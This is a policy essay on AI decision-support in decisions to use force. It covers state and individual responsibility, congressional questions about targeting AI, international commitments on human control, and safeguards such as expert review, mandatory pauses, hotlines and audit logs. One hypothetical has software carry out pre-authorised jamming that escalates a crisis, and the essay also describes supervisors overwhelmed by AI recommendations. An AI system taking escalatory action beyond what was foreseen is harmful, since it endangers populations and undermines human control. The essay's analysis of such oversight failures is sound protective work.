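- The integrator, who connected the model to the command centre's screens, left out a note that nobody had tested it in this strait.
- The analyst had two minutes, wrote "launch likely" and dropped the percentage.
- The commander recommended a strike without ringing the coastguard, which had the ships' planned route.
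- The leader gave the order and never learned that software was involved.

Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials and armed forces, whichever of them made the mistake. Buying, testing and relying on the software were also the state's own acts, so it could not avoid responsibility by blaming the supplier. The neighbour would only have to show that the strike was unlawful, and missing the coastguard's information would count heavily against any claim that the mistake was reasonable.

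Criminal law reaches far fewer people. The crime of aggression, as the International Criminal Court defines it, covers only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, which means the leader and possibly the commander. The attack must also be a manifest violation of the UN Charter, and a sincere belief that missiles were coming would probably defeat the charge. Unless the Security Council refers the case, the court can't try nationals of non-member states for this crime. The developer would answer mainly under its contract, which might barely address advice that leads to war.

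The integrator is the easiest to overlook. Müller and colleagues use the term for people who fit a system into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures, such as project managers, security experts, interface designers and lawyers. They have to explain the model's limits to politicians and officers who often have little technical training, and politics to engineers who may know little about it. Müller and colleagues point out that when something goes wrong, people usually blame either the design or the user. The missing note about testing was neither's fault, since the developer had written it and the analyst never saw it.

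Integrators often have less power than this responsibility requires. Senior users can overrule them or end their contracts, which gives integrators a reason to stay silent. Müller and colleagues use the Signal chat of 2025 as an example of what can happen without integrators. Senior American officials discussed an impending operation in Yemen while a journalist was reading. The encryption worked, but an official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Müller and colleagues say trained integrators would have caught such a risk. They might have, but the officials had chosen an app they should not have used for these discussions, so they could just as easily have ignored a specialist's warning.

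Integrators also struggle to learn from results, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had not gone to war. Even years later, it may be impossible to say whether the software gave good advice, whereas a code has failed if the enemy reads the message. The sunken warships are an unusually clear case because the exercise was real. If the neighbour had been openly hostile, the government could have insisted for decades that it had prevented an attack.

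Müller and colleagues suggest that one existing duty may apply early enough to help. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires the treaty's parties to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful. Müller and colleagues argue that this duty covers AI systems used in decisions on whether to resort to force. This is plausible for software that selects targets for missile crews, but a chatbot that drafts cabinet papers is hard to describe as a method of warfare. The United States is not a party to the protocol.

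### Does AI leave a gap in responsibility?

The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht thinks that using AI in decisions about force leaves a gap in responsibility. AI systems cannot bear blame because they "do not qualify as moral agents", as the abstract of *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* puts it. Nobody else can bear all of it either, because the systems are opaque and many people contribute to each result. Sienknecht proposes that a person take responsibility for what the machine does, roughly as a minister answers for a department's mistakes. An AI oversight body would create the conditions for this.

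The people involved also have incentives to blame one another. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) observe that weapons manufacturers usually say the end user is responsible, while commanders may blame the system's limits or a malfunction. After the strike on the warships, the company would stress that a human made the decision, and the commander would point to the 92%.

Several writers hold instead that the people who decide, or who chose the system, remain responsible. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced, because long-range artillery and strategic bombing had already distanced those who use force from its effects. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, defends even weapons that select and attack targets without supervision. He argues that responsibility stays clear if people limit the weapons' operation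 and targets beforehand. Such limits are harder to write for AI advice on going to war. A government can forbid its forces to act on a single warning source, but it can't list in advance all the ways a forecast of an adversary's intentions might mislead.

The reply is right about formal responsibility. In the case of the two warships, a state is responsible, a leader gave the order, and a person was behind each earlier error, so AI has not created a decision that nobody answers for. Proof and fairness are more serious problems. An inquiry would have to establish what the analyst saw during those two minutes and why the note about testing disappeared. Without a record, the most convenient person to blame might be whoever last handled the report.

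Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes this danger for people who supervise civilian AI agents. Organisations rely on users to keep the system safe without giving them enough authority or resources, and the users become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures that others helped cause. The analyst fits this description, but the leader does not, because a head of government can ask where a warning came from and refuse to act without an answer.

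Proxy responsibility would help with the dispute over blame because everyone would know in advance who must answer. But it would be fair only if that person could also inspect the system and stop its use. Otherwise the official would be another crumple zone, blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

### What Congress has asked

On 12 March 2026, two weeks into the Iran war, more than 120 House Democrats, led by Representative Sara Jacobs, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. They asked what role AI had in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence, and making legal determinations" during the operation, and whether and when people reviewed the AI's output (quoted in Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). They also asked whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target and whether a person had verified this.

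These are good questions about accountability, and the one about legal determinations is unusual, since few people had publicly asked whether software was helping to judge what was lawful. But the quoted questions are all about how American forces fought, not whether AI had shaped the intelligence or the estimates of success that the president received before deciding to attack.

The Pentagon has not published the findings that would answer the questions about Minab. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reported that Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April, "We absolutely have to stay ahead." He named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage.

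On 16 September witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval might not be enough to control decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio. The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutions and an institute for innovative governance, but no serving Pentagon official. The commission is a bipartisan House forum that can't send bills to a vote, so the hearing put criticism on the record without obliging the Pentagon to respond. By 2 November *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still suggesting questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

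The Pentagon's main rule in this area, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons and calls for appropriate levels of human judgement. It is departmental policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told both armed services committees in June that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from killing people without real human control.

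A House draft of the 2027 defence policy bill would bring decision support under such rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for such systems, including systems for operational planning. The guidelines could cover software that helps plan the opening strike of a war, and thus some of the options that reach a president. They would probably not cover a model that White House staff consult, because they would bind only the Pentagon.

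In July, members of both parties also proposed requiring human oversight of AI weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that any limits would most likely be passed through the annual defence bill. The Washington Sun reported in early December that lawmakers were still weighing other changes to that bill, so its AI provisions were not yet law nearly nine months after the letter to Hegseth.

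### Do international rules overlook the decision to go to war?

Governments have discussed AI that selects or attacks targets far more than AI that informs a decision to start a war. Erskine and Miller call this gap a "regulatory blind spot" and attribute it partly to secrecy and to states' reluctance to accept limits on their internal deliberations. Decision-support software also looks harmless because it is several steps away from any weapon and has civilian uses.

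The early documents mostly support this. General Assembly resolution 78/241, from 2023, concerns lethal autonomous weapons. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague that year, and the United States led a political declaration that 51 countries had signed by November. American officials explained at the time that the declaration covered software that supports defence leaders as well as weapons, so Erskine and Miller slightly overstate when they say it treats military AI exclusively as weapons. But they are right that its commitment to legal review refers to humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, and not to the UN Charter's rules on starting wars.

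Later documents are broader. The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that 61 states supported. It mentions the UN Charter and the risks of miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked, in resolution 79/239, for views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The Australian National University responded by submitting the recommendations of Erskine's project on AI and decisions to use force.

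Progress since then has been mixed. The General Assembly adopted another resolution on military AI in December 2025, which led to the exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. It also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, although the United States and Russia were among the states that voted against it. At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not endorse it. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence.

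The gap is smaller than it was in 2023, but the newer texts mostly mention the risk without setting a rule for it. They also leave the UN Charter's rules unchanged, so an aggressive war is illegal whether or not software recommended it. International law does not require anyone to check, record or disclose the software's part in the decision.

### Promises of human control

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because governments have made specific promises about them. Erskine and Miller list an American pledge in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and a joint statement by Britain, France and the United States in the same year. The American pledge covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision to start or end nuclear use, so it applies to warning of an attack as well as to the launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control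 decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Even this wording requires only that a person take part, so an officer could forward a machine-written assessment after ten seconds, and a president could accept it, without breaking the commitment. None of these commitments sets a minimum review time or requires an independent source.

After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, since a person can be "involved" without controlling anything. It appeared in no written statement after the talks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's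 account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

| Commitment | Does it cover the decision to go to war? | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Yes, without mentioning AI | Yes, for all members |
| War Powers Resolution | Yes, without mentioning AI | Yes, in the United States, though presidents dispute parts of it |
| German law on deployments | Yes, without mentioning AI | Yes, in Germany |
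| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Arguably, for some software | Yes, for its parties |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Barely | No |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | In part | No |
| Resolution 79/239 | In part, as a request for views | No |
| Nuclear pledges, 2022 | Yes, for nuclear use | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes, for nuclear use | No |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Possibly | No, and there is no agreed text |

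A promise without legal force can still change how a state trains its officers and designs its command centres. But other states would find it very hard to check whether the state keeps its promise, because the satellite photographs used to count missile silos don't show how long an officer spends reading a warning.

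## Proposals for giving people time and means to check

The law requires governments to justify a war, but it does not tell officials how to check a warning before they act on it. Researchers have proposed several ways to give officials the time and means to check, and an imaginary crisis helps to compare these proposals. At 06:00, software in a military headquarters reports that 200 armoured vehicles have left their barracks in a neighbouring state and are driving towards the border. The software estimates an 80% chance of invasion and recommends bombing two bridges in that state. Pilots must take off by noon to stop the column, so the decision window is six hours. The two states are at peace, so bombing the bridges would be a resort to force.

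### Safety reviews and written roles

Assaad and Williams want trained experts to review a decision-support system before a government uses it in decisions to use force. The reviewers could reject the system or set conditions for its use. They would also name events that trigger a new review, because software that was safe when they approved it may change or be used for a new purpose. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator to enforce this, perhaps modelled on the control of nuclear technology.

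They leave the choice of triggers to the reviewers. Sensible triggers would include a new model version, a new data source and a change of government in the state that the software monitors. The users matter too. In Erskine's policy report, Karina Vold of the University of Toronto warns that a tool can become part of how its users think, so any change in the tool can affect their judgement.

Frequent model updates could defeat the review scheme. If a review takes six weeks and the supplier replaces the model every four, the government must either use versions that nobody has reviewed or stay at least one version behind. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* proposes limits on how quickly models can retrain without human oversight. Such limits would keep a reviewed version in service longer, but its training data would become more outdated.

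Safety reviews work well in aviation, where manufacturers can learn from millions of flights. Software for decisions on war has no such record, but reviewers can still answer simpler questions, such as whether the training pictures included any army vehicles on disaster relief. They would need access to the data, and Ashley Deeks recommends writing that access into the supplier's contract. Nobody could carry out a new review between 06:00 and noon, but staff could consult an earlier one within minutes to learn which situations were missing from the training data.

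Assaad and Williams also want governments to write down what the system does and what each person working with it must do. In the border crisis, this document might name the officer who has to ask whether the vehicles could have a peaceful purpose. It takes very little effort to write, but it achieves nothing if the officer has no time to ask or no power to stop the process.

### Dates, origins and a second source

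A system whose recommendations mix old and new inputs could show the age and origin of each input on the same screen. In the border crisis, officers might see that the photograph of the vehicles is 40 minutes old and the file describing the brigade as an assault unit is three years old. They would then know what to check first.

The date on an entry should show when someone last confirmed it. A database may instead record when someone last edited it, so an entry that has been wrong for ten years could carry last week's date because a clerk corrected its spelling. Labels also add clutter, and naming a secret source on the screen exposes it to more people. Experiments on explanations in general have given mixed results, so it would be worth testing whether dates make people check more or merely reassure them.

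Someone who doubts the file needs another source, because a second chatbot reading the same file would add almost nothing. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo proposes a permanent "challenge function" in Australian defence assessment, focused on intelligence produced with AI. He wants its staff to question the software's output routinely in normal times, so that the habit exists before a crisis. In the border crisis, the team could send a drone along its own side of the border and ask the embassy's military attaché to drive towards the column.

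Requiring a second source to confirm an alarm reduces false alarms but means missing more real attacks. If two independent systems each have the error rates of the 99% accurate warning model described earlier, a government that acts only when both raise the alarm will get a false alarm on about one peaceful day in 10,000 instead of one in 100. It will also miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%. That seems a good trade-off for a decision to start a war, but a small state that could not survive a surprise attack might reject it.

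A challenge team also needs leaders who listen. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023.

### Experts in the loop

Jenny Davis wants subject experts, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, at the centre of any decision on force that involves AI. She calls them "experts-in-the-loop" and considers people with mainly technical skills inadequate for the role. The experts would get basic training in AI, and their employers would keep training and assessing them in their own fields so that they don't lose the skills that qualify them to disagree with the software's output.

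A specialist on the neighbouring state might know that the brigade also handles floods, but a software engineer probably wouldn't. Davis's case rests mainly on argument, though Petrov's knowledge of both his warning system and American war plans helped him in 1983. Such people take years to train, and one of them has to be on call at 06:00.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that human supervisors fail once decisions arrive faster than they can examine them. They compare this to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps accelerating. When the women fall behind, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes, so the supervisor sees none and orders a faster belt. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software or change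 its settings without permission, though formally a person would still have approved everything.

Arithmetic supports these proposals. If an expert can examine 12 items an hour and 30 arrive, 108 will be waiting after six hours. Even if no more arrived, the expert would need another nine hours to clear them, and many would be out of date by then. Three experts could keep up until more than 36 items arrived each hour. Letting software choose which items they see would bring back the problem that Talbert calls the triage trap.

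Hill and Gerras write about intense combat, though, and their evidence is the comedy and statements from Israeli officers who used Lavender. In the border crisis, any overload would be among the analysts whose work produced the 80% figure, and an expert can check that work by sampling. If 10% of 400 vehicle detections were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 88% of the time. Checking the sample at 12 items an hour would take an hour and 40 minutes. This could show the cabinet that the figure was unreliable, though it would not find every mistake.

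### Required pauses

Toni Erskine and Davis fear that organisations will gradually cut the time they allow for checks, until the checks look redundant. A mandatory pause would prevent this. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, by Anisha Mohammed, proposes mandatory human review at thresholds of escalation and "structured delays" before especially risky decisions. The government in the border crisis might have to wait an hour after provisionally deciding to strike, then look at the latest evidence again before giving the order.

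The best support for a pause comes from cases where people used extra time well, such as Kennedy's first week in the Cuban missile crisis and the recheck that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Neither case shows how long a pause should last, so an hour is a guess until someone tests it. Renic suggests doing this with virtual-reality exercises that speed up or slow down a simulated decision, to find the point at which officials stop exercising real judgement.

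An attacker can exploit any delay. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine's report, describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient review makes a state so slow to decide that it no longer deters its enemies. If an adversary knows that its neighbour always needs six hours to decide, it can plan an attack that succeeds in five. The government could keep the length of the pause secret and drop the requirement once shells are landing on its territory. It should be much more reluctant to waive the pause for an attack that is only forecast, because the pause is meant for such cases. Mohammed adds that leaders must be willing to accept the strategic and reputational disadvantages of slowing down, which would be hard for a prime minister whose generals say that the bridges must be destroyed by noon.

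### Limits set in advance

Some analysts would avoid the delay by having people make the important choices beforehand. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, recommends "exercising human authority at machine speed". Designers would build legal and political limits into the software's objectives, screens and escalation thresholds instead of relying on occasional outside review. A person would approve some actions individually and only supervise others, depending on the pace of events and the risk of escalation.

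This lets officials write the limits calmly, with lawyers present, and still have them apply within seconds. Annett would also keep a person in the loop for decisions that commit a state, so her scheme would presumably not let software bomb the bridges.

Now suppose the vehicles are on their way to evacuate a town below a cracked dam, and a power cut has silenced the brigade's usual radio traffic. A year earlier, the headquarters set its software to jam the neighbour's military communications, under an officer's supervision, if more than 100 armoured vehicles approached the border and their radios went quiet. The people who wrote this rule saw jamming as a minor step they could reverse at any time. Every condition is now met, and the software does exactly what they intended. The jamming cuts off the rescuers, and the neighbour's generals take it for the start of an attack.

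Annett's scheme would return the decision to a person when uncertainty or the risk of escalation rises. But somebody has to notice the rise. In this case all the data fit a pattern the designers expected, so the supervising officer has no particular reason to stop the jamming, despite being able to.

Rules that forbid an action work better in unforeseen situations than rules that trigger one. A ban on hostile acts without confirmation from a second source would have prevented the jamming, even if nobody who wrote it had thought of dams. Benjamin Zala similarly proposes restricting the purposes for which a state uses AI-assisted data in nuclear warning. However, requiring a second source could also block the response to a real attack that only one sensor can detect.

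Annett also sees an advantage in speed that can "compress opportunities for political intervention" on the adversary's side. If both states pursued that advantage, each would take away time the other's leaders might use to call off a war.

### Calling the other side

The neighbour's government knows why the vehicles are moving, so the quickest check may be to ask it. Lawfare recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington still gave its messages to a telegraph runner, and the ambassador could only hope that he would not stop on the way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in 1963. Their leaders later used it to try to calm several crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967.

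The United States and China have lines of this kind, but they have often failed. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, eight times the decision window in the border crisis. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), an analyst, Zhao, says that China usually prefers private, direct contact when it fears escalation, and often turns to mediators if it has no direct channel. This suggests that politics, more than a dislike of hotlines, explains the unanswered calls.

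In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Both points were still unclear on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel.

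According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, each government would use the channel to report serious incidents involving its own models. This would help if, for example, the Americans knew that one of their drones had malfunctioned and was flying towards a Chinese base. It would help much less with a false warning of attack, because officials who believed the warning would not know they had a malfunction to report. Elmgren and Koh proposed a similar channel before the announcement, but would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. They want civilian agencies to run it and exchange routine messages, so that it works when needed. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would add shared definitions and joint reviews after incidents, and adapt the existing defence channels to cover military AI.

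A state could also lie in its message. It could report a cracked dam when it is about to attack, or blame a first strike on a software malfunction. Deeks thinks that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so even an honest report might not calm them. Still, a call gives officials a specific claim to check, for example by looking for a damaged dam in satellite pictures. *Call me maybe*, a report from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, finds it highly uncertain how well hotlines work in crises and warns that existing ones may fail in a nuclear war. It still concludes that they are worth having, because even a small chance of limiting such a war could save an enormous number of lives.

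### Records for a later inquiry

United Nations University proposes auditable records for military AI, like an aircraft's black box. For the border crisis, a useful record would contain the inputs, a copy of the model, the recommendation, and the times each official opened and approved it. Current practice can fall far short of this. The US military admitted to Airwars that it could not tell which of its strikes had used AI.

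Even complete records have limits. Erskine and Davis point out that nobody can audit each step by which a machine-learning system reaches its output, and Osoba argues that technical explanations will not settle who is accountable. A log can show that a minister approved a strike after reading one page for 40 seconds, which may be more useful to an inquiry than an account of the model's calculations. It might also encourage the minister to read for longer. But ministers who fear the log may make decisions in conversation instead, and foreign spies would want to obtain the archive. Deeks wants governments to be open about their reviews of AI errors, with existing reviews of civilian casualties as a model, but the unpublished findings on Minab show how easily a government can withhold such casualty reviews.

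### Six hours at the border

The times below are assumptions, but they show which of these measures a government could use before noon.

| Step | Time needed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| New safety review | Weeks | No, but staff can read an earlier one |
| Reading the age and origin of the data | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Expert review | 50 minutes | Yes, if the experts are on call |
| Drone flight and attaché's report | 3 hours | Yes, if they start by 06:30 |
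| Call to the neighbour | 30 minutes | Yes, unless the line requires notice |
| Cabinet meeting | 1 hour | Yes |
| Required pause and second look | 1 hour | Yes |
| Sending the order | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Vote in parliament | A day or more | No, but ministers can brief party leaders |
| Inquiry | Months or years | No, but its records start at 06:00 |

The steps that fit would take seven hours if done one after another. If the experts, the drone crew and the diplomats all started at 06:10, the same steps would take five hours and 40 minutes, leaving 20 minutes to spare. A government that had never practised would probably lose those 20 minutes finding contact details. The expert would also have time to sample the vehicle detections, because that work would be done before the drone returned.

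While the checks continue, the army could still move troops to its own side of the bridges and evacuate the nearest villages. The neighbour might see those movements as preparation for an attack, so the diplomats should explain them in the same call.

In a one-hour window, reading the data labels and sending the order would leave only 20 minutes for everything else. The experts could give a first impression and someone could try the hotline, but the drone, the full cabinet meeting and the pause would not fit. The government would depend mostly on what it had prepared, such as the earlier safety review and a ban on striking without a second source.

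In the six-hour version, the neighbour's duty officer mentions the dam at 06:40, and by 09:10 the drone has photographed boats on the army's trucks, so the cabinet has no strike to approve. If the drone had photographed artillery and bridging equipment instead, the order would have gone out at 11:40 on the same schedule, and the government would have had much better evidence that an attack was imminent.
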